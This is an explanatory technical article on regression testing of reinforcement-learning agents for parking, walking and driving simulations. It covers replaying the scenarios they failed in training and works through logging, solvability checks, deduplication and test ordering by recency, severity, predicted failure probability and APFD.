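# Regression testing of reinforcement-learning agents on scenarios they failed before

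## What is tested and why past failures are run first

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trial and error. It observes a situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, it learns to prefer actions that bring more reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights.

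An agent fails many times while it learns. Developers can store the conditions of those failures and test the finished agent on them, much as software engineers keep a test for a bug they have fixed. This is regression testing on past failures, or failure replay for short.

### The parking agent and two other test beds

Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, used a parking task in the HighwayEnv simulator. The agent controls a car's throttle and steering and has to park it in a particular one of 20 slots, facing the right way. Each attempt, called an episode, ends when the car is parked correctly, hits a parked car, or runs out of time. Collisions and timeouts both count as failures.

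Before the episode starts, the tester sets four things, which together make up the scenario:

| Setting | Permitted values | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal slot | 1 to 20 | 20 |
| Parked cars | any slots except the goal | 3, 5, 6, 8, 13 |
| Starting position | x from −10 to 10, y from −5 to 5 | (0, 0), the centre |
| Heading | 0 up to 1, where 1 would be a full turn | 0 |

A computer represents each scenario as a list of 24 numbers: one each for goal and heading, two for position, and one per slot to mark whether a car stands there. The limits are meant to keep every scenario solvable. No valid scenario blocks the goal slot or starts the car too close to the others to manoeuvre, so a failure reflects a fault in the agent rather than an impossible test.

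Papers also call a scenario an environment configuration or an initial condition. A scenario differs from the observations the agent receives at each step. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) defines a test case as the initial setting alone, and the tester changes nothing after the agent's first action.

During training, the scenario varies from episode to episode so that the agent cannot memorise one layout. The training log records each scenario and its outcome. Biagiola and Tonella trained their parking agent for 8,789 episodes, until it had succeeded in 100 in a row. After they discarded the first 30% of the log, 206 failures remained. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked with a parking log of 5,099 episodes and 132 failures. Developers also save copies of the agent during training, called checkpoints. Each failure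 in the log shows how the agent behaved at that point in training, and the finished agent may behave quite differently.

Another common test bed is a simulated humanoid that has to stay on its feet. The scenario is its starting pose and, in some versions, the speeds of its joints. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, had it stand, while Biagiola and Tonella had it walk for 300 time steps, so the two studies' failure rates are not comparable.

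A simulated car drives along a randomly generated track, and the scenario is the shape of the track. Uesato and colleagues used the racing simulator TORCS and counted any collision with a wall as a failure. Biagiola and Tonella, and later Xu and colleagues, used the DonkeyCar simulator, where the agent steers by camera images and fails when it leaves the road.

### Failure probability

The same agent can pass a scenario on one run and fail it on the next, because the simulator, the policy or both may involve chance. Uesato and colleagues therefore separate the scenario x, which the tester sets, from every source of randomness that the tester can neither set nor observe. The failure probability of a scenario is

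f(x) = P(failure | scenario x),

the share of runs from x that would end in failure if one could repeat them for ever. The overall failure rate p is the average of f(x) over the scenarios expected in use, with common scenarios weighing more than rare ones.

Two agents with the same failure rate p can differ in how useful their past failures are for testing. Suppose a parking agent fails in one episode out of 200. It might fail half the time in 1% of scenarios and never in the rest, or it might have the same 0.5% chance of failing in every scenario. In the first case, rerunning past failures is useful because the agent is likely to fail in those scenarios again. In the second, it finds no more failures than running any other scenarios.

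The average also depends on which scenarios it includes. Uesato and colleagues trained their driving agent on tracks with sharper turns than the ones they tested it on, which cut its failure probability roughly twentyfold. Its failure rate in training would not have measured how often it failed on the test tracks.

### Two senses of regression testing

Software engineers run regression tests after they change a program. The textbook chapter *Test Selection, Minimization, and Prioritization for Regression Testing* defines regressing as returning to a previous and usually worse state. Yoo and Harman (2010), in *Regression Testing Minimisation, Selection and Prioritisation*, explain that the tests are meant to provide confidence that the changes do not harm existing behaviour. Test suites grow with the software, often until running the whole suite becomes impractical. Much research therefore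 deals with which tests to keep, select and run first.

In the strict sense, a regression test covers something that used to work. The definition from the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), which publishes the standard vocabulary of software testing, appears in imbus' *regression testing* and concerns defects that a change has introduced or uncovered in unchanged areas of the software. Running a case that once failed is called confirmation testing. The glossary in imbus' *The software testing technical terms* describes it as a check, after a repair, that the old failure does not come back. ISTQB's *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing* (2019) lists the two separately under change-related testing.

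By that standard, failure replay is closer to confirmation testing, because its cases are scenarios that the agent or an earlier checkpoint failed. Calling it "regression testing on past failures" stretches the term. Used alone, "regression" keeps its strict meaning of a scenario that an earlier version passed and a later version fails.

A test set built only from recorded failures will miss most regressions, because it leaves out the scenarios that the agent has always passed. When Xu and colleagues ran their final parking agent on 4,547 scenarios from the log, the agent failed 20 that the log recorded as passes, and failure replay would have skipped all of them.

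An engineer who edits one function in an ordinary program can often skip the tests for code that the function does not affect. This is not safe with a neural network policy, because a training update shifts weights that help compute the action in every situation. Further training that improves parking in slot 20 may worsen it in slot 3. Uesato and colleagues tested 50 checkpoints of a humanoid agent, with 160,000 episodes for each, and found that reliability did not rise steadily over training and that taking the last checkpoint would not have given them a robust agent.

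Scenario results also depend more on chance than conventional test results do. A conventional test that passes on an unchanged program will normally pass again, but a scenario with a failure probability of 0.3 passes seven times in ten, so one pass is weak evidence. Biagiola and Tonella ran each of their humanoid and driving scenarios ten times and counted a scenario as a failure if more than half of the runs failed. This rule reduces the noise, but a scenario that fails three of its ten runs still counts as a pass.

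### What random testing costs

The usual way to test an agent is to draw scenarios at random and count the failures. For common failures this works well. For rare ones it is expensive, and a short calculation shows why. If the overall failure rate is p, the probability that n independent random episodes all succeed is

(1 − p)^n ≈ exp(−np).

If an agent fails with probability p in each episode, the chance of seeing no failures in n = 1/p episodes is exp(−1), or about 37%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3/p episodes. Confidence that the failure rate is below some level ε therefore requires on the order of 1/ε episodes, even if the agent succeeds in all of them.

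Biagiola and Tonella's training ended after 100 successes in a row, but an agent that fails in 1% of scenarios would pass 100 random episodes in a row more than a third of the time. Xu and colleagues note that one simulator run can last tens of seconds. At 30 seconds a run, the 3,000 episodes needed to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000 would take 25 hours on one machine. For a rate of one in 100,000, the test would take more than 100 days.

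Uesato and colleagues trained humanoid agents for fewer than 300,000 episodes, and the median agent then failed about once in 110,000 episodes. A random test of 300,000 episodes would still have about a one in fifteen chance of finding no failures, and finding a single failure took 77 hours on average.

For real roads they imagine a manufacturer for whom one crash outweighs the benefits of 100 million faultless miles. To be reasonably confident that the car is worth deploying, that manufacturer would have to test-drive it for at least 100 million miles. (Their appendix contains a slip that a test planner should not copy. It puts the chance of missing every failure in 2/p episodes above one half, while the formula beside it gives exp(−2), about 13.5%.)

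Reward is of little help in finding scenarios where a well-trained agent did badly without quite failing, because, as Lin and colleagues point out, such an agent earns high rewards nearly everywhere. In Cart Pole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, every successful episode earns the same reward. They instead use the difficulty of the task, which a person can often judge from its definition. For example, a pole that starts with more speed is harder to balance. Testing difficult cases first, while still spreading tests over the whole range, cut testing effort by more than half compared with random tests. Difficulty is an imperfect guide, though, because an agent may manage a hard case and fail an easier one.

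### Why earlier failures are a good place to look

The training log is another guide, and the developer already has it. Uesato and colleagues observe that a tester who knew exactly f(x), the probability that the agent fails in scenario x, would find a failure fastest by repeatedly running the scenario where it is highest. This would take 1/f(x) runs on average, against 1/p for random scenarios, where p is the average failure probability. Nobody knows f(x), but past failures let the developer guess where it is high without further runs.

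The guess rests on an assumption. Agents from earlier in training, Uesato and colleagues write, typically fail "more often but in related ways" to the final agent. They illustrate it with an idealised case in which the failure probability splits into two factors,

f(x, θ) = g(x) · h(θ),

where θ stands for the checkpoint. The factor g(x) depends only on how hard the scenario is, and h(θ) only on how weak the checkpoint is. Say the final agent fails once in 10,000 episodes and an early checkpoint once in 100. Ten failures of the final agent take about 100,000 episodes to collect, and ten failures of the early one take about 1,000. Because both agents share g(x), their failures fall on the same scenarios in the same proportions, and the cheap failures are as informative about hard scenarios as the expensive ones.

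Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that real agents do not divide this neatly. The approach is insufficient if the final agent's failures are nothing like the earlier ones.

Biagiola and Tonella make a similar assumption but leave out the start of training, when the agent acts at random and often fails whatever the scenario. Later failures can also mislead, because the agent still takes some random actions to explore, and one of those may have caused a failure that the finished agent would never repeat.

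Xu and colleagues reran the scenarios in a parking log with the final agent, which passed 71 of those recorded as failures. Based on their figures, about 40% of the recorded failures failed again, while about 0.5% of the recorded passes failed. A tester can expect the first failure after two or three runs when drawing from the recorded failures, and after about 70 when drawing from all the logged scenarios.

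The same calculation gives a weaker contrast for the humanoid and the car, about ten to one. These figures are rough because each label comes from a single run, but in all three test beds they support running the recorded failures first. Doing so is also quick, since one pass through all 132 parking failures takes a little over an hour at 30 seconds a run.

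## Building the set of past failures

To use a past failure as a test, the tester must be able to recreate it. Training already produces most of the necessary data. Xu and colleagues take each scenario and its outcome from the log, along with the agent's observations, actions and rewards at every step. Biagiola and Tonella trained their main failure predictor on only the scenario and a pass-or-fail label. Those two items are enough to run a case again, but the tester can't tell from them why the agent failed or whether the case still matters.

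### What to log

| Record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Scenario parameters | Nobody can recreate the starting conditions |
| Random seeds | Nobody can repeat the chance events of the original episode |
| Checkpoint | The tester cannot tell early failures from late ones, or rerun the agent that failed |
| Exploration noise | A crash that followed a random action looks like a fault in the policy |
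| Simulator version and settings | A change in the simulator looks like a change in the agent |
| Outcome, and the rule that defines failure | Cases with different definitions of failure end up in one set |
| Closeness to failure | A narrow pass looks as safe as an easy one |

Scenario values need to be stored at full precision. In Biagiola and Tonella's walking task, each joint's starting position and speed differs from a reference value by at most 0.03. Rounding to two decimals would leave about seven possible values for each, and the rerun might start from a pose that the agent can handle. If a generator builds the scenarios, storing the finished track or layout is safer than storing the generator's seed, because a later change to the generator could make the same seed produce a different scenario.

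A random seed is the number that starts a program's sequence of random numbers. Reusing a seed normally reproduces the sequence, but it does not guarantee the same episode. Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025) report in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* that episodes of BipedalWalker, a task in which a two-legged robot crosses rough ground, do not repeat exactly because rounding errors build up in the physics engine. A newer agent will also choose different actions, which changes the episode even if the seed is the same. The seed is mainly useful for rerunning the old checkpoint to see what went wrong.

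The log should record the rule used to define failure, because the rule varies even within one task. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) counts a BipedalWalker run as a failure if the robot falls within 300 steps. Mehta and colleagues require the robot to stay upright for 2,000 steps, so a fall at step 1,000 counts as a failure only under their rule.

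A pass-or-fail label also doesn't show how narrow a pass was. Biagiola and Tonella scored some of their episodes between 0 and 1, with 0 for a failure. For the humanoid, they measured how close its abdomen's height came to the limits that define a fall. For the car, they used its greatest distance from the centre of the track. For parking, they used the length of the episode, which is a weaker measure because a long episode may only mean that the car started far from its slot.

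These measures help most when failures are scarce. When Biagiola and Tonella trained their agents on easier scenarios and dropped the start of each log, they had only 17 failures left for the parking agent and 13 for the driving agent.

### Early failures

A tester can learn little about a scenario's difficulty from an early checkpoint's failure. Suppose an early checkpoint fails in 95% of hard scenarios and 90% of easy ones. One failure then multiplies the odds that the scenario is hard by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. If a later checkpoint fails in 20% of hard scenarios and 1% of easy ones, one failure multiplies those odds by 20.

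Biagiola and Tonella used their 30% cut to choose past failures both for replay and as starting points in the search for new ones. The cut left 270 failures for the humanoid and 194 for driving. In their paper, the 30% mostly refers to all episodes, but in one passage it refers to the failures. The difference can be large because failures cluster at the start of training. In a log of 1,000 episodes with 200 failures, 150 of them in the first 300 episodes, dropping the first 30% of the episodes leaves 50 failures, while dropping the first 30% of the failures leaves 140.

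They tuned the cut for their failure predictors, models that estimate from the log whether the agent will fail a scenario, but did not compare 30% with other cuts for replay. They tried nine cuts between 5% and 80%, each with four sizes of neural network, and trained every combination ten times. From the models that caught at least 10% of the failures, they chose the one whose predicted failures were most often real. The best cuts were 50% for parking, 10% for the humanoid and 30% for driving. Even with these cuts, only about a quarter of the predicted failures in parking and driving were real, compared with 62% for the humanoid.

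A tester should not copy these tuned cuts for a replay set, which needs the cases that the finished agent is likely to fail. Biagiola and Tonella checked the predictors against the log's own labels, on a sample that left out only the first 5% of training, so they chose the cuts that best predicted failures during training.

Dropping more of the early log makes the remaining cases more relevant to the finished agent, but it leaves fewer of them and may remove the only example of some kind of failure. In replay, an irrelevant case only takes time to run. It does more damage in a failure predictor, where it can distort the estimates for other scenarios. If simulation takes little compute, it makes sense to keep more of the early cases. To choose the cutoff, a tester can rerun a few failures from each tenth of the log with the finished agent, then drop the early part where the agent fails on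 them no more often than on random scenarios.

An episode's position in the log is also only a rough guide to the agent's skill. When Biagiola and Tonella trained the humanoid on easier scenarios, it got worse again after the initial phase. The 30% cut left about 800 episodes, and 318 of them were failures. For a log like this, it would be better to cut at the point where the failure rate drops and stays low.

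### Failures during exploration

If a random exploratory action caused a crash, the log lists a failure for a scenario that may never have been a problem.

If the developer kept the checkpoint that failed, the tester can run it again from the same scenario with exploration switched off. Several runs are better than one because the simulator may also be random. If the checkpoint passes ten out of ten runs, exploration or bad luck probably caused the original failure. If it keeps failing, the policy at that point in training was the cause.

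Running only the finished agent cannot show which scenarios it failed before. If it passes a scenario that the log lists as failed, it may have learned to handle that scenario since, which would make the label outdated.

Test conditions should match how the agent will run once deployed. Some agents still sample their actions from a probability distribution after training. If the developer plans to deploy the agent that way, the tester should leave the sampling on.

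Some exploration failures may be worth keeping. If one odd steering command put the car off the road, the car had little margin for error, and a small disturbance in use might have the same effect. Moving such cases to the back of the queue is a reasonable alternative to deleting them.

### Invalid and impossible scenarios

A failure counts against the agent only if some other sequence of actions would have succeeded. Simple rules can exclude the most clearly impossible scenarios. For the humanoid, Biagiola and Tonella accept only starting values within 0.03 of the reference pose. Their driving tracks may not cross themselves or contain a turn sharper than 170 degrees. The check should cover every scenario added to the set, especially those that someone has edited or combined. Biagiola and Tonella's example of combining two parking scenarios places one car at y = 7.5 at the start, although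 their limit is 5.

Two of their rules are instead meant to keep tracks from being too easy. Each track must have at least three curves, including one of at least 120 degrees. Their searches still found failures without these two rules, which suggests that the agent can fail on easier tracks too. A tester who applied the rules to failures from other sources might discard real ones.

Scenarios can also be solvable but fall outside the agent's intended use. Labelling these is more practical than deleting them, because if a developer deliberately trains an agent on harder scenarios than it will meet in use, deleting them all could leave few failures to replay.

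Rules of this kind do not prove that a scenario is solvable. In a small, discrete world, a program can check directly. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) describes mazes in which an exhaustive search, capped at 500,000 states, confirmed that the goal was reachable. The study also computes the smallest number of actions needed, which gives another measure of closeness to success:

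progress = 1 − (actions still needed at the end) / (actions needed from the start).

An agent that stops 5 moves short in a 20-move maze scores 0.75. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) uses a reachability check for worlds with keys and locked doors. The check must track the order in which the agent opens doors, because a task that still requires standing in front of a locked green door becomes impossible once the agent has opened the only green door.

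For larger worlds, Biagiola and Tonella resumed training on the failed scenarios that their searches had found, and the agents learned to complete all of them. If an agent completes a scenario after more training, that proves the scenario can be solved, at least where luck plays little part. An agent that still fails may have had too little training or may learn badly, so the scenario could still be solvable. This check should use a copy of the agent so that the one under test does not change.

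Kang and colleagues use a second agent to keep impossible scenarios from inflating the failure rate. Their scenarios, in the driving simulator CARLA, consist of 66 numbers with too many unstated constraints to check one by one. Instead, they let an independently trained agent with a low failure rate try the same scenario, and count the first agent's failure only if the second one succeeds. This also discards solvable scenarios that both agents fail, which may include the hardest and most useful tests.

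Mehta and colleagues' tool, AIProbe, replaces the second agent with a search program. AIProbe spreads its test scenarios evenly across the permitted range of each setting. In each scenario, the program tries sequences of the agent's own actions in the simulator and backs up when one leads to a crash or another forbidden state. If the program reaches the goal and the agent does not, AIProbe records an agent error. If there is no safe route to the goal, it records an environment error. The table gives the average results per run of 10,000 scenarios for the standard version of each agent.

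| Task | Solvable | Impossible | Agent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 9,975 | 25 | 263 |
| Three agents moving to separate landmarks | 9,939 | 48 | 98 |
| Flappy Bird | 1,375 | 933 | 268 |
| Grid with lava | 3,185 | 6,815 | 0 |

In the lava grid, the agent failed about 68% of the scenarios, but every failure came from a grid with no safe route. Without the check, a developer who put all of these failures in a replay set would have had thousands of tests that no agent could pass.

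The other results are less clear. In Flappy Bird, the search ran out of time on about 7,700 scenarios, so most remain undecided. In a separate comparison with a limit of 30 minutes per scenario, AIProbe's search classified 817 Flappy Bird scenarios as impossible. A plain breadth-first search, which tries shorter routes before longer ones, could establish this for only 20, so the other classifications are less certain. The aircraft figures are also inconsistent, since the paper's tables give the standard agent's total failures as about 54 in one place and 483 in another.

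The agent failed about 7,900 of 10,000 BipedalWalker scenarios. AIProbe's search can't determine which of those were impossible, because it only works if the same actions always have the same effect. A second agent, as in Kang and colleagues' method, suits simulators like BipedalWalker better.

A tester can avoid many solvability checks by first running the finished agent on the past failures. Any scenario it passes is solvable, so only those it still fails need a check. If a check finds successful actions, they are worth storing as a reference solution. The test format in *ProbeAgent* (2026) includes one alongside the environment, the instruction and the program that determines success.

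### Near-duplicates

A replay set can also fill up with copies, especially if the tester adds failures found by searching near old ones. Xu and colleagues treat two scenarios as the same if all their numbers match after rounding to four decimals. In one of their driving experiments, a search that started from logged failures proposed 50 scenarios per run. On average, the agent failed 36.8 of them, but 33.0 of those were exact copies of failures already in the log.

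Exact matching misses a track that differs from another by one degree in one bend. Clustering can group such cases. Biagiola and Tonella used k-means, which divides cases into k groups around k centres, to measure how varied their failures were. The same method can thin out a replay set. To choose k, they used the silhouette score, which for each case is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is its average distance to the other cases in its group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. A score near 1 means that the case fits its group well. They accepted a larger k only if the score rose by at least 20%, so as to ignore random variation. Xu and colleagues object that a single k can bias a comparison, and they report results for every k from 2 to 40.

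Raw scenario values can give misleading distances for clustering. In the parking scenarios, headings of 0 and 0.99 are less than four degrees apart, but their numerical difference is almost the largest possible. The goal slot runs from 1 to 20, so it can easily outweigh the heading. Rescaling the values and treating the heading as an angle before clustering would avoid both problems.

Clustering the agent's trajectories instead groups failures by what happened, such as a slow fall or a sudden one. Both teams padded shorter trajectories with zeros to make the lengths equal, so episode length also affects the groups. Trajectories also depend on the agent that produced them, so if they come from old checkpoints, the tester should rerun the cases on the finished agent before deciding that two of them show the same fault.

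Keeping one case per cluster saves time but can miss failures. Suppose a cluster holds ten past failures, and each has a 40% chance of failing again. Testing only one of them misses the problem 60% of the time. Testing all ten would miss it only 0.6% of the time if the results were independent. Similar cases tend to pass or fail together, so the real gap is smaller. A cluster may also contain two different faults, and Xu and colleagues warn that clusters are only a proxy for distinct causes.

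For a small set, such as the 132 failures in Xu and colleagues' parking log, the time saved hardly justifies this risk. Their driving log has 663 failures, which would take 55 hours to test at 30 seconds a run and ten runs each. A set that large may be worth thinning, preferably by running several cases from each large cluster and storing the rest. If one of the chosen cases fails, the tester can run the stored cases most similar to it to find out how far the problem extends.

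## Choosing the order: recency, severity and predicted risk

The order of a replay affects how soon the tester finds the agent's failures, but not which stored cases it fails. A set of 132 parking cases takes about an hour to run once, so any order will do. Order matters more when a set takes days to run, or when a single failure is enough to stop a release.

The best order also depends on the purpose of the test. Someone deciding whether to release an agent may need to find only one failure, while someone repairing it wants to find as many as possible in the time available.

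### The recency rule

Uesato and colleagues used past failures as a simple alternative to random testing and called the method prioritized replay. With a time budget added, it works as follows:

1. Collect the scenarios that led to failures in training, and drop any that lie outside the test conditions.
2. Sort them by the date of the failure, most recent first.
3. Run the current agent on each scenario in turn.
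4. Stop at the first failure or when the budget runs out.
5. If the agent passes every case and some budget remains, continue with random scenarios.

A tester who wants a full list of failures keeps going after the first one.

Recent failures are promising scenarios to retest first, for two reasons. A late checkpoint has nearly the same weights as the finished agent, so the two should behave alike. The agent has also had less time to correct a late failure. Biagiola and Tonella point out that an agent may meet similar scenarios later in training and adapt to them. This is less likely when the failure occurs 200 episodes before the end of training than when it occurs 5,000 episodes before.

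Both reasons are weaker for failures caused by exploration. When Uesato and colleagues trained their humanoid, several copies of the agent gathered experience in parallel, each with a different amount of random noise in its actions (standard deviation 0 to 0.4). They replayed the failures copy by copy, from the least noise to the most, starting with the most recent failure in each. They report that sorting by recency alone was "slightly worse", but give no figures.

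Sorting failures strictly by noise can put a very old failure ahead of a new one because of a trivial difference in noise. If each of the 32 workers used by Uesato and colleagues had its own noise level, neighbouring levels would differ by only about 0.013. Grouping failures into a few broad bands of noise, then sorting by recency within each band, would avoid this.

The rule is also less useful when few failures occur late in training. Biagiola and Tonella stopped training after 100 successes in a row, so even the newest failure in such a log is at least 100 episodes old. In the driving experiment by Uesato and colleagues, fewer than 20 of the training failures were possible under the test conditions, so the order of testing them hardly matters. The agent passed all of them.

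Running the newest failures first can also be a poor choice if the agent under test is not the last checkpoint. For the humanoid, Uesato and colleagues tested the version with the lowest estimated failure rate, which could come from any point in training. The newest failures in a log may then belong to a later, weaker version. In that case it makes more sense to start with failures from the checkpoints closest to the version under test, whether earlier or later.

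Software engineers use a similar rule. *Reinforcement Learning for Test Case Prioritization* (2020) includes it as a baseline called Sorting, which puts recently failed tests first. They run the same tests on successive versions of the software, so each test builds up a history. A training log usually has only one result per scenario, because each episode starts from a new scenario. The tester can then tell how old a failure is, but not whether it was a one-off. A replay set gains a comparable history only after the tester has run it on several versions of the agent.

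### Harm and margin

A tester may prefer to start with the worst failures, judged either by the harm done or by the margin, meaning how far the agent was from success. These measures can rank failures differently. A car that clips another at high speed may have missed a safe path by two centimetres, while a car that times out on the far side of the car park has failed by a wide margin but damaged nothing.

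Biagiola and Tonella show both kinds of failure in the parking task. In one episode the agent runs out of time because it can't get the car into the slot at the right angle, and in another it hits the car next to the slot. Both episodes get the same pass-or-fail label. The reward is different for a crash and a timeout, but the penalty for hitting a parked car is constant, so harm has to be measured separately to tell a scrape from a serious collision.

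| Measure | Kind of severity | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | Harm | Ignores what the car hit |
| Lowest torso height | Margin | Nearly the same for all falls if the episode ends at the limit |
| Greatest distance from the road centre | Margin | Nearly the same for all failures if the episode ends at the road's edge |
| Steps before a fall | Margin | Useful only where the task is to stay up |

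Squaring the impact speed is reasonable because a collision's energy grows with the square of the speed. A crash at 40 km/h releases four times as much energy as one at 20 km/h.

In Biagiola and Tonella's walking task, the abdomen's height h has to stay between 1 and 2, so their measure of closeness to failure is

margin = the smallest value, over all time steps, of min(h − 1, 2 − h).

A robot that dips to 1.05 and recovers has a margin of 0.05, and one that stays between 1.3 and 1.7 has a margin of at least 0.3. For the car, one passage in their paper gives the smallest distance from the centre of the track instead of the greatest. This is evidently a mistake, since a car that leaves the road may have crossed the centre line earlier, which would make its smallest distance zero.

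These margins grade passes well, but every failure scores 0 on Biagiola and Tonella's scale, so they cannot rank a set made up only of failures. To rank failures, a tester can let the simulator run for a second or two after the agent crosses the limit and record how far past it the agent goes, or record how long the agent lasted. In one of Biagiola and Tonella's humanoid episodes, the robot went down steadily and fell after just over 70 steps. In another, it recovered from a partial fall at around step 120 and fell after about 200. The first is arguably the worse failure of balance.

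Margins become more useful once the tester has replayed the set, because cases that the last version passed narrowly can then run before those it passed easily. Both margin and harm depend on the agent that produced them, so values from an early checkpoint may be badly out of date.

Episode length is a weak measure of severity. In the parking task, it depends partly on how far the car starts from its slot. A crash also ends the episode early, so a tester who ran the longest failures first would leave the quickest crashes until last. In the walking task, a longer episode is a better result, because the robot stayed up longer.

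Biagiola and Tonella's results fit this criticism. They searched for new failures using predictors trained on either pass-or-fail labels or the continuous measures. In searches of 100 scenarios each, the label-trained predictors found an average of 3 failures for both the humanoid and driving, while those trained on continuous measures found 12 and 10. For parking, where the continuous measure was episode length, both kinds of predictor found an average of 3. The three tasks differ in many other ways, but Biagiola and Tonella also attribute the parking result to the measure.

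### Estimated failure probability

Recency and severity are indirect guides to what the current agent will do. If the tester can estimate the failure probability f(x) of each stored case, the natural order is from highest to lowest. This order minimizes the average time to the first failure when each case gets one run, all runs take equally long and the results are independent.

Suppose three cases have failure probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Run in that order, the test takes on average

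1 + 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 1.68 runs

before it finds a failure or reaches the end of the list. The second term is the chance of needing a second run, and the third is the chance of needing a third. In the opposite order the average is 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 2.53 runs.

If some cases take longer than others, the tester should sort them by failure probability divided by running time, highest first. A 10-second case with a failure probability of 0.2 should run before a 60-second case with a probability of 0.5, because its failure probability per second is higher (0.02 versus about 0.008).

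A failure predictor can supply the estimates. A tester can also use the results of several agents. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, run a set of m agents on each test and define its difficulty as

difficulty(x) = (number of agents that fail x) / m, if at least one agent passes,

and as 0 if they all fail. With five agents, a scenario that three of them fail scores 0.6, and the highest possible score is 0.8. The zero excludes scenarios that no agent has shown to be solvable. Betten and colleagues designed the score to select tests that expose weaknesses in any agent, but it can also serve as a rough estimate of risk for a new one.

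Cases that every agent failed belong on a separate list, rather than at the back of the replay queue, until the tester has checked whether they can be solved.

The score is also slow to compute, because running five other agents on every case takes five times as long as running the agent under test. The extra work is worthwhile only if the developer will reuse the same set of cases on many later versions. Betten and colleagues have this use in mind, since developers often train several agents while tuning the settings.

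When the log has too little data for either method, the task definition can still suggest which cases are risky. Lin and colleagues list such clues for nine common test environments. For example, more vehicles on the road make a CARLA scenario harder, and larger obstacles make BipedalWalker harder. In Cooperative Navigation, where several agents must reach separate landmarks without colliding, the risk is higher when the agents start close together.

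### Combining risk, harm and variety

Sorting by probability alone puts frequent minor failures ahead of rare serious ones. Multiplying the probability by the harm gives the expected harm of a case. In this invented parking example, a timeout has a harm of 1:

| Past failure | Failure probability | Harm | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Scrape against a parked car | 0.30 | 5 | 1.50 |
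| Collision at speed | 0.05 | 50 | 2.50 |

The collision now goes first and the timeout last, the reverse of the order by probability.

The order depends on both the severity rating and the failure probability. If the tester rates the collision at 25 instead of 50, its expected harm falls to 1.25 and the scrape goes first. If the rating stays at 50 but the true failure probability is 0.005, the collision's expected harm is only 0.25 and it goes last. Uesato and colleagues note that predictors trained on weaker agents typically overestimate the failure probability. The order stays the same if all estimates are too high by the same factor, but it can change if the estimates are further off for rare cases, for which the log has the least data.

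A tester who trusts neither list can alternate between them, skipping any case that has already run. If the better list would reach its first failure on run k, the combined list reaches one by run 2k. Uesato and colleagues suggest the same safeguard for estimating failure rates. They run random testing alongside their own method, which at most doubles the number of runs needed.

The cases at the top of any of these lists may be nearly identical, so variety also matters. Lin and colleagues' method for generating tests places each new test as far as possible from its nearest earlier one. With tests at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, the next goes at 1, which is 0.3 from its nearest neighbour, and the one after that at 0.5. A tester can adapt this to a replay set. Each time the agent passes a case, the tester next runs the stored case that differs most from those the agent has passed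 so far.

This works best if failures occur in blocks, because a pass then makes nearby failures less likely. Lin and colleagues found such blocks in the agents they examined, but they also found isolated failing points, and a pass near one of those is not evidence that the point itself will pass.

As a comparison from conventional testing, Betten and colleagues mention Birchler and others, who use a genetic algorithm to order tests of driving software so that quick, varied simulations run first.

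### Prioritized Level Replay

A training method with a similar name uses time in the opposite way. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, choose which scenarios an agent should practise again. Their scenarios are levels of computer-generated games and mazes. The probability of choosing level i from those already visited is

P(i) = (1 − ρ) · P_S(i) + ρ · P_C(i),

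where ρ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the time term. The two parts are

P_S(i) = (1/rank_i)^(1/β) / Σ_j (1/rank_j)^(1/β)

P_C(i) = (c − C_i) / Σ_j (c − C_j).

The first part depends on the level's rank by learning-potential score, with the highest score ranked 1. As it plays, the agent predicts how much reward is still to come, and the score is the average size of its error over the latest episode. β sets how strongly the choice favours the top ranks. In the second part, c is the number of episodes so far and C_i is the episode in which the agent last played the level, so the probability rises with the time since then.

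For their main benchmark, Jiang and colleagues set both ρ and β to 0.1. If there are three levels, ranked 1, 2 and 3, and the agent last played them 10, 90 and 900 episodes ago, their chances of selection are about 90%, 1% and 9%. The third level is more likely to be selected than the second because the agent last played it ten times as long ago.

The recency rule would start with the level that the agent failed most recently. Jiang and colleagues instead favour levels the agent has not visited for a long time, because a level's score dates from the last visit and becomes less accurate as the agent changes. Their method improved test scores only when it used both the level's score and the time since the last visit. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) applies the same mix to its stored levels.

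Using the formula to order regression tests would be a mistake. Levels far beyond the agent's ability tend to score low, because the agent learns to expect failure there and so its predictions are accurate. A case that the agent fails every time could therefore end up near the bottom of the order, when a tester would want it near the top.

The time term is more useful. A strict recency rule may never reach the old cases if the set is too large to run in full on every version, and their results then become outdated. Reserving a tenth of the runs for the cases that have gone longest without being run would prevent this.

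### Scoring an order with APFD

Software testers compare orders with the average percentage of faults detected, or APFD. For n tests, of which m fail,

APFD = 1 − (sum of the positions of the failing tests) / (n × m) + 1 / (2n).

In ordinary software testing, the score uses the position of the first test that reveals each fault. Here, each case that still fails counts as a separate fault. A higher score means the failures come earlier.

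Suppose a replay set has eight cases, A to H, and the current agent still fails A, C and F.

| Order | Sequence | Positions of failures | APFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recency | A B C D E F G H | 1, 3, 6 | 0.65 |
| Severity | D F A C H B G E | 2, 3, 4 | 0.69 |
| Alternating | A D B F C H E G | 1, 4, 5 | 0.65 |

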